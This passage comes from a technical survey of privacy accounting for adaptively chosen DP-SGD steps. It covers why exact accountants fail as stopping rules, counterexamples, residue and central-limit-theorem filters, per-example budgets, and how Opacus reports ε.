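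A more direct argument, derived from a standard theorem in probability rather than taken from the 2016 paper, shows that the penalty persists. Suppose the developer keeps q and σ fixed and decides only when to stop. An odometer that uses only the settings then gives a predetermined sequence of readings U₁, U₂, and so on. The losses of the steps are independent draws from one distribution, with mean m and variance v. The variance is positive because ℓ(y) changes with y, and finite because ℓ(y) grows at most linearly in y and y has normal tails.

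The law of the iterated logarithm describes how far such a sum strays from its mean in the long run. With probability 1,

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\frac{L_t-mt}{\sqrt{2vt\,\ln\ln t}}=1 .$$

If an odometer's readings eventually stay below mt + c√(2vt ln ln t) for some c < 1, the privacy loss exceeds the reading infinitely often. An attacker who waits long enough can stop the run at one of those moments, so the odometer fails with probability 1, whatever its δ.

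For a long run whose length is fixed in advance, the loss is close to normal, and a margin of about 4.26√(vt) above the mean is enough at δ = 10⁻⁵. An odometer's margin has to come close to √(2vt ln ln t) infinitely often, and its ratio to the fixed-length margin grows without limit. A filter avoids this because it guarantees only that the loss stays within the full budget.

The ratio hardly matters in practice, because √(2 ln ln t) doesn't reach 4.26 until t has more than 3,800 digits. For 1,000 steps with normally distributed losses and δ = 10⁻⁵, a bound of the form mt + c√(vt) that holds at every step needs c ≈ 5.1 instead of 4.26, which makes its margin about a fifth wider. Subsampled steps have skewed losses, so these figures are only a rough guide for them.

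The Rényi odometer from the previous section satisfies the law of the iterated logarithm, but crudely. At q = 0.01, σ = 1 and order 8, its reading rises by 0.000894 per step, while an approximation by Tran and colleagues puts the mean loss per step at ½q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1), or about 0.000086. Because the reading rises about ten times as fast as the mean loss, the gap between them eventually exceeds any margin of size √(t ln ln t), but this also makes the readings very loose on very long runs.

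### Using an exact accountant as a stopping rule

The obvious way to turn an exact accountant into a filter is to convolve the privacy loss distributions of the steps so far with that of the proposed step, and run the step only if the total stays within the budget. Regehr and colleagues call this the natural filter.

The budget can be a single (ε, δ) pair or a whole privacy curve. To write the curve, let γ = e^ε and let

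$$H(\gamma)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;1-\gamma e^{-L})\big],$$

where L is the privacy loss with outputs drawn under D. H(γ) is the smallest δ that works at that ε for the comparison of D with D′. A higher curve means less privacy. The curve also includes values of γ below 1, which correspond to negative ε and carry information about the reverse comparison of D′ with D.

With a full curve H_B as the budget, the natural filter continues while the composed curve is at or below H_B for every γ. With an (ε, δ) budget, it checks only γ = e^ε. This check is exact if the developer fixes the steps before the run, but that does not guarantee it works when the developer chooses the steps during the run, even though the Rényi and Gaussian filters do.

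### A run that passes every check

Tran and colleagues constructed a counterexample from three subsampled Gaussian steps, each with q = 0.5 and noise of standard deviation 1. The dataset D contains one record and D′ is empty. The output always has mean 0 under D′, but it has a nonzero mean under D whenever the record is in the batch.

The first step has mean 1.3. The developer then chooses the other two steps according to the first output:

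| First output | Means of the next two steps | Equivalent noise multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.65 | 0.1, then 10 | 10, then 0.1 |
| Above 0.65 | 2, then 2 | 0.5, then 0.5 |

The cutoff is 0.65, halfway between 0 and 1.3, where the first output is equally likely under D and D′. A higher output is evidence that the record is present, and a lower one is evidence that it is absent.

The two continuations leak information in different ways. The step with mean 10 gives the record away almost completely if the record is in the batch, which happens half the time. Otherwise that continuation reveals very little. The continuation with two means of 2 gives moderate evidence more reliably. Their privacy curves cross near γ = 0.971:

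| γ | H for means 0.1 and 10 | H for means 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 0.971 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The tightest possible budget sets H_B, at each γ, to the larger of the values for two fixed runs, one that always continues with means 0.1 and 10 and one that always continues with means 2 and 2. Whatever the first output is, the natural filter compares the chosen continuation with this budget and lets the run finish.

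At γ = 0.971, numerical integration gives a δ of about 0.56 for the fixed run with means 0.1 and 10, and about 0.55 for the fixed run with means 2 and 2. The budget is therefore about 0.56. The adaptive run has a δ of about 0.575, which exceeds the budget even though both of its branches passed the check.

The excess, about 0.017, is nearly the same at γ = 1 (ε = 0), where comparing D with D′ gives the same δ as comparing D′ with D. A natural filter whose budget is a single (ε, δ) pair, here ε = 0 and δ of about 0.56, therefore also fails on this example. Tran and colleagues also found that the violation remains after they convert the one-directional curves into an add/remove guarantee.

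Nobody would train a model with these settings, since a δ above one half offers hardly any privacy. The example rules out a proof that the natural filter is valid for subsampled Gaussian steps in general, but it doesn't show how large the excess would be at δ = 10⁻⁵ with ordinary noise.

### Why the branches can pass while the run fails

The composition formula for the curve H shows where the excess comes from. Let ℓ₁(y₁) be the loss from the first output and let H^(y₁) be the curve of the continuation chosen after it. The curve of the whole run is

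$$H_{\text{run}}(\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim D}\Big[H^{(y_1)}\big(\gamma\,e^{-\ell_1(y_1)}\big)\Big].$$

The first output determines where to read the continuation's curve. The point moves to the left of γ if the output favours D and to the right if it favours D′.

A fixed run uses the same continuation after every first output, even where its curve is the lower of the two, whereas the adaptive run can switch. At γ = 0.971, a first output above 0.65 moves the reading point into the region where the curve for means 2 and 2 is higher, and an output below 0.65 moves it to where the curve for means 0.1 and 10 is higher. In both cases, the developer's rule selects the continuation with the higher curve. The adaptive run's value is therefore the average of the larger values, while the filter's check covers only the larger of the two averages. The average of a maximum is never smaller than the maximum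 of the averages, and it is strictly larger here.

This is plausible from an attacker's point of view. If the first output suggests that the record is present, further moderate evidence is useful, but if it suggests that the record is absent, moderate evidence will rarely reverse that conclusion, and an output that sometimes reveals the record's presence is more useful.

Regehr and colleagues turned this into an exact formula for the worst-case cost of any filter. Let Γ be the filter's rule, and let Γ|L₁ be what remains of the rule after it has accepted a first step with privacy loss distribution L₁. Write ⊕ for convolution. Then

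$$\text{Cost}(\Gamma)=\sup_{L_1\ \text{allowed by}\ \Gamma}\Big\{L_1\oplus \text{Cost}(\Gamma|_{L_1})\Big\}.$$

The supremum is the smallest privacy loss distribution that is at least as bad as every distribution in the set, and its curve is the pointwise maximum of their curves. The formula is a Bellman equation, the standard tool for sequential decision problems. The equation defines the best value from the current position as the best combination of a next move and the best value from the position that move leads to.

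For a first step L₁ followed by either L₂ or L₂′, the natural filter makes sure that

$$\sup\{L_1\oplus L_2,\; L_1\oplus L_2'\}\preceq B,$$

where ⪯ means "at least as private as". But the equation shows that the guarantee needs

$$L_1\oplus\sup\{L_2,\,L_2'\}\preceq B .$$

The second condition is at least as strict as the first. Tran and colleagues proved that it cannot be loosened, because for any chosen γ, some rule for selecting the continuation based on the first output comes arbitrarily close to the bound. The rule usually has to change with γ, so no single rule attains the whole worst-case curve. This helps little when a developer has an (ε, δ) budget, because the budget concerns only one value of γ.

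In principle, a developer could solve the Bellman equation for a list of permitted settings and use the result as a valid certificate. This is difficult because the state after t steps is an entire distribution instead of a number, and the solution has to cover every distribution the run might reach.

When the second step depends on the first step's output, making the first step more private can also increase δ for the whole run at some values of ε, even if the rule for choosing the second step stays the same. Tran and colleagues compared a run whose first step satisfied 0.1-GDP with one whose first step satisfied 0.3-GDP, which is less private. Both runs then used a 0.01-GDP second step if the first output was below 0.3, and a 2-GDP step otherwise. The privacy curves of the two complete runs crossed. Comparing a run with its plan one step at a time is therefore safe when the plan's privacy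 parameters don't depend on the outputs, as in the earlier rule about staying within planned limits, but not in general when both runs adapt.

### When the natural filter is valid

The two conditions above agree if one continuation has the higher curve at every γ, because switching then gains nothing. In that case, someone could reproduce the more private continuation's output by adding randomness to the less private continuation's output.

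Regehr and colleagues proved that the natural filter is valid for every budget if every two of the privacy loss distributions that the permitted steps can produce, alone or composed with each other, are comparable, so that they form a single chain from most to least private. If two are not comparable, there is a budget that an adaptive run can exceed. The theorem leaves out distributions with fewer than two finite loss values, which hardly occur in practice.

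The simplest chain comes from a run with fixed q and σ. More steps always reveal at least as much as fewer, so any two possible totals are comparable. A developer who adapts only the stopping time can therefore use an exact accountant, consistent with the earlier observation that the guarantee for the planned maximum length still holds.

If the noise can change, the possible continuations usually no longer form a chain. In the earlier example with two Rényi orders, the continuation with 50 steps at σ = 0.8 has a smaller divergence at order 6 than the one with 1,100 steps at σ = 1, but a much larger one at order 8. If one continuation revealed everything that the other did, its divergence would be at least as large at every order. So neither dominates, and a developer who may choose between σ = 1 and σ = 0.8 can't rely on the natural filter for every budget.

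Regehr and colleagues worked out the answer for several families of steps, and the counterexample by Tran and colleagues supplies the last row.

| What the filter knows about each step | Budget | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| A μ-GDP parameter, as for full-batch Gaussian noise | Any | Yes |
| (0, δ)-differential privacy | Any | Yes |
| ε with δ = 0, at most two steps | Any | Yes |
| ε with δ = 0, three or more steps | Any | No |
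| (ε, δ) | (ε, δ) | No |
| (ε, δ) | GDP with an added δ | No |
| Any exact privacy curve | GDP | No |
| Exact curve of a Poisson-subsampled Gaussian step | Any | No |

"No" with "any" budget means that the filter fails for at least one budget. It may still be valid for others.

The rows for δ = 0 are consistent with the filter that adds up the ε values, which is valid for any number of steps. That filter uses a looser total than the natural filter, which composes the steps exactly. The natural filter therefore permits longer runs, and these can overspend. Single steps with δ = 0 are comparable because the one with the larger ε is always less private, but two small steps together may not be comparable with one larger step. Overspending therefore becomes possible at three steps, because after the first step the developer can choose between finishing with one larger step and finishing with two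 small ones.

### The gap in the converse

Showing that a chain makes the filter valid is easy. The converse, that incomparable continuations always lead to failure for some budget, is harder to prove, and the two 2026 papers initially differed on how to prove it.

Crossing curves alone aren't sufficient. The first step's losses must also sometimes move the reading point into a region where one curve is higher and sometimes into a region where the other is higher. If the loss takes only a few widely spaced values, the reading point might always skip one of these regions.

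Tran and colleagues originally assumed that some permitted step had unbounded losses. Regehr and colleagues pointed out that this assumption is too weak, because unbounded losses can still have gaps between their possible values. They noted that the argument works under the stronger assumption that some permitted step has losses that fill a continuous range.

The corrected theorem by Tran and colleagues has two conditions. They credit Matthew Regehr with finding the gap in the earlier version. The first condition is that at least one permitted step has a trade-off function that is differentiable on some interval, with a derivative that isn't constant there. The second is that two possible continuations have trade-off functions that cross with different slopes. Poisson-subsampled Gaussian steps and Laplace noise satisfy the first condition, but steps with discrete noise generally don't. The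 correction doesn't affect the three-step counterexample, which rests on a direct calculation.

Regehr and colleagues avoided the smoothness condition by proving that if two privacy loss distributions are incomparable, at least one of them can serve as the first step. Otherwise the two curves would have to cross each other in a pattern that repeats at ever larger and smaller values of γ, and curves with that pattern can't stay between 0 and 1, as privacy curves must. Their version therefore covers distributions with finitely many loss values. These include the grid approximations that numerical accountants use in place of continuous distributions, so discretizing doesn't avoid the problem.

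### How far a run can overspend

For symmetric steps, Regehr and colleagues also bounded the damage. A step is symmetric if telling D from D′ is exactly as hard as telling D′ from D, at every γ. If a natural filter with budget (ε, δ) allows up to k symmetric steps, the run satisfies (χ(ε+1), χδ)-differential privacy, where

$$\chi=O\Big(\big(\ln k+\ln(1+1/\varepsilon)\big)\ln(1/\delta)\Big).$$

Both parameters grow by at most a polylogarithmic factor, meaning a power of logarithms, apart from the extra 1 added to ε.

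The proof sorts privacy losses by size into ranges, each twice as wide as the one before. It then replaces every step with a random choice among noisy bits, one for each range, and gives each range its own running budget. Separate budgets that add up are easy to analyse when steps are chosen adaptively. The replacement allows every run that the natural filter allows, so a guarantee for the replacement also covers the natural filter. The number of ranges grows like ln k, which is why ln k appears in χ.

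The result describes growth rates but gives very little information about an actual run. For k = 1,000, ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the constants in the proof guarantee only an ε of 5,760 and a δ of about 0.047. Regehr and colleagues didn't try to optimise the constants, and they leave open whether a constant factor would be enough. The counterexample, meanwhile, exceeds its δ by only about 3%. The true worst case for ordinary DP-SGD settings could be anywhere between these two extremes.

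The theorem also doesn't apply to DP-SGD with subsampled batches. It requires the privacy loss to have the same distribution when D and D′ are swapped, and subsampled Gaussian steps don't meet that condition. At q = 0.01, the loss for D against D′ is never below about −0.01 but can be arbitrarily large. Swapping the datasets reverses the sign, so the loss for D′ against D is never above about 0.01 but can be arbitrarily negative. Only full-batch Gaussian steps (q = 1) meet the condition, and for them the natural filter is valid anyway.

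A developer could avoid this by replacing each step's curve with the larger of its two directional curves before composing. The new curve is symmetric and at least as high as the original in both directions, so the theorem covers a natural filter that uses it. But Tran and colleagues show that making each step symmetric first can give a looser total than composing each direction separately and combining them at the end. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that uses this tighter method on subsampled steps.

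### Why a single Rényi order avoids the problem

At a fixed order α, the cost of a step is one number, and any two numbers are comparable. The worst case then passes through the sum:

$$r_1+\max(r_2,\,r_2')=\max(r_1+r_2,\;r_1+r_2').$$

The left side is the quantity the Bellman equation requires, and the right side is what the filter checks, so checking each branch is enough.

Rényi accounting achieves this by measuring something that the first output can't rearrange. At order α, it tracks the average of e^((α−1)L). For an adaptive run, this average is

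$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim D}\Big[e^{(\alpha-1)\ell_1(y_1)}\,c(y_1)\Big],$$

where c(y₁) is the corresponding average for the continuation chosen after y₁. The first output multiplies c(y₁) by a positive factor, and this factor is the same for every continuation the developer might choose. So the continuation with the largest c is the worst choice after every first output, and switching between continuations never produces a larger total than always taking that one. With an exact curve, the first output instead changes the point at which to read the curve, and so it can change which continuation is worst.

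The earlier rule that lets a run continue while any one order is within budget lacks this advantage, because the order that keeps the run within budget can differ between branches. Its proof has a gap at the same point where the natural filter fails. Each branch passes a check, but no single bound covers all the branches.

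## Getting a tighter guarantee than the Rényi filter

A filter that uses a single Rényi order is valid but overstates the privacy loss. For the running example of 1,000 steps at q = 0.01 and σ = 1, the order-8 filter certifies an ε of 2.11 with the sharper conversion. If the developer fixes the same steps in advance, an exact accountant gives about 1.8. (This figure and the other exact values below come from a saddle-point approximation, which estimates the tail of the privacy loss from its moments.) A filter that permits these steps can't validly certify less than the exact value, so a better filter could lower ε by at most about 0.3 in this example.

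There are five main ways to try for some of that saving.

| Approach | Is the guarantee proved? | Gain for DP-SGD with subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| A short menu of schedules | Yes, if the developer fixes the menu in advance | ε of about 1.9 instead of 2.11 in the example below |
| Gaussian residue filter | Yes | None |
| Central limit theorem filter | Only in a limit | Understates the loss at ordinary settings |
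| Filter based on actual outputs | Yes | Untested, and very hard to compute |
| A budget for each example | Yes, with Rényi accounting | Small in well-tuned full-batch tests, with a large computing cost under subsampling |

### A short menu of schedules

An exact accountant fails as a stopping rule because the developer can choose each continuation based on the earlier outputs. But if the developer lists the possible continuations before the run, an exact accountant can compute the privacy guarantee for the worst way of choosing among them based on those outputs.

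Suppose the run starts with 800 steps at q = 0.01 and σ = 1. The developer then looks at the transcript and picks one of two endings:

- Ending A has 200 more steps at σ = 1.
- Ending B has 1,500 more steps at σ = 2.

At order 8, the two complete schedules have Rényi privacy losses of 0.894 and 0.889, so the Rényi filter guarantees an ε of 2.11 for this run. If either schedule were fixed in advance, its exact ε would be about 1.8.

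The definition of differential privacy gives a simple bound for the adaptive choice. Take any set S of transcripts and split it into S_A, where the run used ending A, and S_B, where it used ending B. The transcripts in S_A are exactly as likely as they would be if the developer had fixed ending A from the start, and the same goes for S_B. If the fixed schedules are (ε, δ_A)- and (ε, δ_B)-differentially private, then

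$$\Pr_D[S]=\Pr_D[S_A]+\Pr_D[S_B]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr_{D'}[S]+\delta_A+\delta_B .$$

So the developer can certify each schedule at δ/2 and report the larger ε, which is about 1.9 in the example. The argument works for any number of schedules and switch points, with δ divided by the number of complete schedules. Each doubling of that number adds about 0.1 to ε, so at eight schedules the bound rises to about 2.1 and the Rényi filter is just as good.

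Adding δ_A and δ_B is slightly wasteful, since the developer can pick only one ending after any given output. The exact worst case replaces the sum with a maximum:

1. Compute the privacy loss distribution L₁ of the first 800 steps.
2. Compute the privacy curves H_A and H_B of the two endings.
3. At each γ, take the larger of the two values.
4. Average the result over the losses of the first stage:

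$$\delta(\varepsilon)=\mathbb{E}_{\ell\sim L_1}\Big[\max\big(H_A(e^{\varepsilon-\ell}),\,H_B(e^{\varepsilon-\ell})\big)\Big].$$

5. Repeat with D and D′ exchanged, and keep the larger δ.

Regehr et al. and Tran et al. both proved that no rule for choosing the ending can exceed this value. In the example, the answer lies between 1.8 and 1.9, because either ending alone requires 1.8. When the software puts the curves on a grid, it has to round them up, or the result is an estimate and not a bound.

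With many switch points, the number of schedules grows too quickly to list them. The developer can avoid this by offering the same menu at every switch, whatever happened before. For example, the run could consist of ten blocks, each with either 100 steps at σ = 1 or 750 steps at σ = 2, which have similar costs at order 8. There are 1,024 possible schedules, but the accountant can work backwards from the last block. Let V_k be the worst-case curve from block k to the end, with V₁₁(γ) = max(0, 1 − γ) for a run that is over. Then

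$$V_k(\gamma)=\max_{s\in\{A,B\}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\ell\sim L_s}\big[V_{k+1}(\gamma e^{-\ell})\big],$$

where L_s is the loss distribution of a block with setting s. Each direction of comparison takes only about twenty averages over the whole curve.

This approach limits the developer to settings on the menu, and every schedule must include the privacy loss from the noised metrics used to choose among them. Stopping early needs no extra entries.

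### Residue filters

A menu isn't possible when nobody can predict the next step. For this case, Regehr and colleagues developed residue filters, which keep track of the remaining budget instead of the amount used. The remaining budget is a full privacy loss distribution. If the current budget is B and the next step has distribution L, the filter must choose a new budget B′ such that

$$B'\oplus L\preceq B.$$

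If L alone exceeds B, the filter refuses the step.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With one step left, the filter accepts only a step within B, so the run stays within B. Suppose the claim holds for k steps. After a first step L, the rest of the run is at least as private as B′, whatever the developer chooses. The whole run is therefore at least as private as B′ ⊕ L, which the condition keeps within B. The proof never has to pass the worst case over continuations through the convolution, which is the step where the natural filter fails.

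The hard part in practice is finding a large B′ that satisfies the condition. For Gaussian budgets, Regehr and colleagues' Gaussian residue filter uses a binary search between 0 and μ to find the largest μ′ for which a μ′-GDP analysis followed by the actual step is still μ-GDP. The ordinary Gaussian filter, as in *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy*, instead finds the smallest ν for which the step is ν-GDP, then subtracts ν² from μ².

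The two filters differ for steps that are private with δ = 0. For a small ε, the ordinary filter deducts about (π/2)ε² from μ², while the residue filter deducts close to ε² when the remaining budget is large. At ε = 0.1, the deductions are about 0.0157 and 0.0100. The residue filter therefore permits about π/2 ≈ 1.57 times as many of these steps, which in the limit is as many as a developer could run with everything fixed in advance.

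The privacy guarantee holds for any budget, but the saving is proved only for very large ones. The theorem's error term is at most 4ε²/μ′², so a saving is guaranteed only while μ′ is above about 2.6, which corresponds to an ε of about 14 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The filter may well save something at smaller budgets, and it never deducts more than the ordinary filter.

### Why a Gaussian budget does not recover amplification

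Regehr and colleagues leave the use of residue filters in private machine learning to future work. A derivation shows that the Gaussian version of these filters gives no tighter guarantee for the steps that DP-SGD uses.

Suppose the budget is μ-GDP, the next step is a subsampled Gaussian step with rate q and noise multiplier σ, and the filter sets the new budget to μ′. The residue condition says that a μ′-GDP analysis followed by the step reveals no more than a μ-GDP analysis. Rényi divergence can't increase under post-processing, so at every order α

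$$\frac{\alpha\mu'^2}{2}+r(\alpha)\le\frac{\alpha\mu^2}{2},$$

where r(α) is the Rényi cost of the step. For whole-number orders, the formula for r(α) contains a sum of positive terms, and keeping only the last one gives

$$r(\alpha)\ge\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\!\Big(q^{\alpha}e^{(\alpha^2-\alpha)/(2\sigma^2)}\Big)=\frac{\alpha}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\ln\frac1q .$$

Combining the two inequalities and multiplying by 2/α gives

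$$\mu^2-\mu'^2\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sigma^2}-\frac{2\ln(1/q)}{\alpha-1}.$$

The last term vanishes as α grows, so the filter has to deduct at least 1/σ² for every q above zero, the same amount the ordinary Gaussian filter deducts. At q = 0.01 and σ = 1, order 100 alone requires a deduction of 0.907.

High orders measure the extreme tail of the privacy loss, and subsampling doesn't change how fast this tail falls off. A Gaussian budget has to cover the whole tail, including probabilities far below any δ that matters. A residue filter for DP-SGD would need a different form of budget, perhaps one that sets aside a small δ for the tail.

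The same tail affects the filter for arbitrary steps proposed in *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Koskela, Tobaben and Honkela, 2022). It composes the exact privacy curves of the steps so far and lets the run continue while the total stays below the μ-GDP curve. The natural filter isn't valid for such a budget in general, so they claim a weaker guarantee than μ-GDP. If the total is below the Gaussian curve on every path, its Rényi divergence is at most αμ²/2 at every order α, so the Rényi filter theorem covers the run.

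That proof is sound, but it requires the total to be below the Gaussian curve at every ε. For T subsampled steps, this means μ² ≥ T/σ², as derived above. Koskela and colleagues instead approximate μ numerically, arguing that the total loss of a long run is nearly normal. They tested this with DP-SGD on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, for 50 epochs with batches of 300 and σ = 2. That is about 10,000 steps, so the strict condition would require μ to be at least 50 for anyone whose gradients always reach the clipping norm. A much smaller μ can fit well over the range of ε that people care about, but the result is an estimate.

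### A filter from the central limit theorem

Tran and colleagues' filter explicitly relies on the total privacy loss being close to normal. They proved a central limit theorem showing that this holds for fully adaptive runs if no small group of steps dominates the loss and if the sums of the steps' conditional means and variances are nearly the same on every path. An adaptive run usually doesn't meet the second condition, so the filter enforces it. It tracks the mean loss, and when the budget is nearly gone, it lowers the clipping limit for the last step so that the step uses exactly what is left.

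For a small sampling rate, the filter charges each step

$$\tfrac12 q^2\left(e^{\mu^2/\sigma^2}-1\right),$$

where μ is the length of the person's clipped gradient. With lengths measured in units of the clipping norm, the worst case is μ = 1. For q close to 1 the charge is ½q²μ²/σ². If the total stays within a budget B, the run is approximately √(2B)-GDP.

This guarantee is asymptotic. As q goes to zero and the number of steps grows like 1/q², the error Δ in the trade-off function shrinks in proportion to √q. The proof doesn't give the constant of proportionality, so a developer can't compute the error for a particular run.

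In the running example, the filter charges each step 0.0000859. Over 1,000 steps, this gives a μ of 0.41 and an ε of about 1.62. If the same steps are fixed in advance, their exact ε is about 1.8, so the filter's ε is too low even without adaptivity.

Tran and colleagues tested the approximation by simulation. They fixed q and let the noise and clipping norm depend on earlier outputs through a rule based on AdaGrad, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes to past gradients. For each q and each direction of comparison, they simulated 10¹⁰ runs, enough to measure the tail of the privacy loss directly.

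| Sampling rate q | Measured error Δ | Claimed GDP parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0035 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.0145 | 0.56 |
| 0.199 | 0.0258 | 0.79 |
| 0.801 | 0.0146 | 1.42 |
| 0.95 | 0.0047 | 1.45 |

The error shrinks towards both ends, as the theorem predicts. At q = 0.1, the claimed Gaussian curve understates the measured privacy loss, so it isn't a valid certificate there. Tran and colleagues acknowledge this and note that such approximations have the same weakness in fixed-length runs. They tested only one adaptive rule and didn't search for the worst one.

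Even the smallest error in the table is too large for the usual δ of 10⁻⁵. If the trade-off function can be off by Δ in both error rates, δ must increase by (1 + e^ε)Δ for the (ε, δ) guarantee to be valid. With Δ = 0.0035 and ε = 1, the increase is about 0.013, more than a thousand times the usual δ. If the error kept falling like √q, q would have to be below about 6 × 10⁻⁹ to bring the increase down to 10⁻⁵.

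The simulation did show a much lower privacy loss than a Rényi filter at order 1 would certify with the same budget. But a bound at order 1 limits the average loss and barely constrains rare large losses, so it is much easier to improve on than the order-8 filter. For now, the theorem is mainly useful as evidence that Rényi accounting loses precision when it reduces each step to one number, and that this imprecision can be avoided even when the steps are chosen adaptively.

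### Filtering on the actual outputs

All the filters so far calculate a step's privacy loss from its settings, whatever the step outputs. The filter in *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (April 2026) uses the privacy loss of the actual outputs instead, so the run can continue for longer when the noise happens to hide people well.

The decision to stop can then reveal something, so Taylor and colleagues have the filter decide one step early. Before seeing output i, the filter uses the earlier outputs to decide whether there will be a step i + 1, and it releases output i either way. The stopping decision therefore never depends on the latest output.

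The developer first chooses a maximum number of releases N and two small probabilities, δ̃ and θ. The filter allows step i + 1 only if, with probability at least 1 − θ over the coming output i, the chance that step i + 1 takes the total loss above ε is at most δ̃. The three numbers must satisfy

$$\tilde\delta+\theta(1-\tilde\delta)N\le\delta .$$

The filter uses part of δ to obtain its information, reserving roughly θ for every round the run might last. Taylor and colleagues proved that, under this condition, any sequence of mechanisms satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

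They tested the filter on simulated counting queries with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2 and at most 48 releases. They set δ̃ = 0.00056 and θ = 0.0000092, which corresponds to δ = 0.001. In this simple case, the rule just requires the actual loss to stay about 4.0 below ε. The filter usually allowed more queries than the additive, advanced composition and Rényi filters, though it was slightly more likely than the Rényi filter to stop very early, after an unlucky output. They didn't compare it with the Gaussian filter, which is exact for these queries and so would have been harder to beat.

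This work does not include a test of the method on DP-SGD. A basic obstacle is that the filter requires the actual loss for every pair of neighbouring datasets and must account for every request that might come next. The simulation compared only two datasets, whereas in DP-SGD the comparison must cover everyone who might have been in the data.

A generic bound on the actual privacy loss, one that allows every gradient direction, would be very large. In a model with a million parameters, Gaussian noise with σ = 1 has a length of about 1,000 clipping norms. If someone's clipped gradient pointed in exactly the same direction as the noise, the actual privacy loss of that step would be about 995 at q = 0.01. Such a person may not exist, but the bound has to cover them. Worst-case accounting avoids this problem because it averages over the noise for one person at a time, and any one person's gradient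 is extremely unlikely to align with the noise.

Taylor and colleagues suggest restricting the permitted requests to reduce the computation needed for the check, and combining actual losses with Rényi accounting. Restricting requests would not remove the problem of unknown people.

### A budget for every example

Worst-case accounting also assumes that every gradient reaches the clipping norm. Many gradients are smaller, especially on examples the model already predicts well. Feldman and Zrnic therefore give each example its own Rényi budget and calculate its privacy loss from the size of its own gradients.

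In full-batch training, an example with clipped gradient g adds

$$\frac{\alpha\|g\|^2}{2\sigma^2C^2}$$

to its own total at order α. When the next charge would take an example over its budget, the algorithm leaves that example out, or shrinks its gradient to fit. The other examples continue. Feldman and Zrnic proved that if every example has budget B, the whole run has Rényi cost at most B, so the final (ε, δ) guarantee is the ordinary one.

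The charge has to cover every dataset that contains the example, not just the actual one. Otherwise, removing Alice's data might change Bob's charge and therefore when he drops out, and his absence would reveal something about Alice even after her own budget had run out. Adding Gaussian noise to a sum of gradients already meets this requirement, because Alice's charge depends only on her own gradient and the transcript.

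Feldman and Zrnic compared this method with ordinary private gradient descent on MNIST. The filtered runs continued after the ordinary run had to stop, training on the examples that still had privacy budget.

| ε | Settings | Ordinary accuracy | With individual budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Tuned | 93.29% | 93.64% |
| 0.5 | Tuned | 94.62% | 94.90% |
| 1.0 | Tuned | 96.25% | 96.25% |
| 0.3 | Clipping norm too large | 84.47% | 92.25% |
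| 0.5 | Clipping norm too large | 92.07% | 94.30% |
| 1.0 | Clipping norm too large | 94.45% | 95.33% |

The gains from individual budgets are smaller than the variation between runs when the settings are tuned. They are large when the clipping norm is set too high, because most gradients are then well below it and ordinary accounting wastes most of the budget. Individual budgets are therefore most useful when the developer can't tune the settings, for example because the data stays on users' devices.

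The filtered runs also picked the model with the highest training accuracy from eight checks, without adding noise to those checks. Feldman and Zrnic estimate that picking the model privately would use less than 1% of ε.

Koskela and colleagues proved a version of the filter with Gaussian accounting. At ε = 0.8 and σ = 100, it allows 495 full-batch steps instead of 420. They then tried individual budgets on hospital records from the MIMIC-III database, training a model to predict which of 25 acute conditions a patient has. With good settings, overall performance hardly improved. The method also widened the differences between groups of patients. Once examples began to drop out, the loss fell for the group that the model already predicted best and rose for the others. Patients whose records are hard to predict have larger gradients, so they use up their budgets first and the later steps train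 without them.

#### Subsampling and extra computation

Individual Rényi budgets remain valid under subsampling. An example whose clipped gradient has length ‖g‖ has an effective noise multiplier of σC/‖g‖, and the usual formula for subsampled steps then gives how much of its budget each step uses. In the running example at order 8, someone whose gradients are always half the clipping norm has an effective σ of 2, so a budget of 1.0 covers 8,638 steps for them instead of 1,119.

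But the developer has to charge every example at every step, including those not in the batch. A subsampled step has a smaller privacy loss because the batch is kept secret, so the reduction applies to every example, sampled or not. Charging only the sampled examples would make the charges depend on the secret choice of batch, which the filter theorem doesn't allow. The developer therefore needs every example's current gradient at every step. At q = 0.01, that is about 100 times as many gradients as ordinary DP-SGD computes. Feldman and Zrnic note that subsampled training then takes as much computation per step as full-batch training, and they used full batches in their experiments.

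Exact curves would also require more computation, because each example has its own sequence of noise levels and so its own privacy loss distribution. Koskela and colleagues reduce this computation by rounding the effective noise levels to a short grid and computing one Fourier transform per grid value in advance. This makes the accounting fast, but the gradients still have to be computed. The exact curves also don't give a valid filter on their own. Tran and colleagues have a version of their central limit theorem filter with individual budgets. This version allows subsampling but has the same asymptotic guarantee as the original.

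#### Why the balances must stay private

A record's remaining budget depends on its past gradients, and therefore on its contents. A list of remaining budgets would show which records were unusual for the model, and the privacy guarantee for the training run doesn't cover publishing it. A person may see their own remaining budget, because it depends only on their record and the noisy outputs.

The number of examples still in use is private too, but the developer needs it to know when to stop, because the noise overwhelms the few remaining gradients once most examples have dropped out. One person changes this number by at most one, so the developer can release it with noise and count the privacy loss, or use a private threshold test. How much of its budget each example used is also private, so the developer can't report a lower ε when most examples used little. The guarantee for the whole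 run is still the budget that every example received.

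## Checking an accountant's output and a published claim

A privacy accountant prints an ε for whatever settings the developer enters. Whether that ε is a guarantee depends on how and when the developer chose the settings, which most libraries don't record.

### What libraries do when the settings change

Opacus, Meta's library for private training in PyTorch, logs a run as a list of phases, each with a noise multiplier σ, a sampling rate q and a number of steps. Changing σ or q during the run starts a new phase. At each of 151 orders between 1.1 and 63, the Rényi accountant adds up the Rényi divergence bounds for all phases and converts the total to an ε. It returns the smallest ε. Saying that this ε holds for an adaptive run is the plug-in claim, which no theorem supports.

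The accountant doesn't compare the total with a budget or stop the run. The Opacus API reference lists a scheduler for changing the noise, but no filter or odometer. The Opacus function that finds the noise level for a target ε assumes a fixed number of steps or epochs and uses Rényi accounting by default. Opacus also has a Gaussian accountant, which displays a warning that it "can underestimate privacy expenditure".

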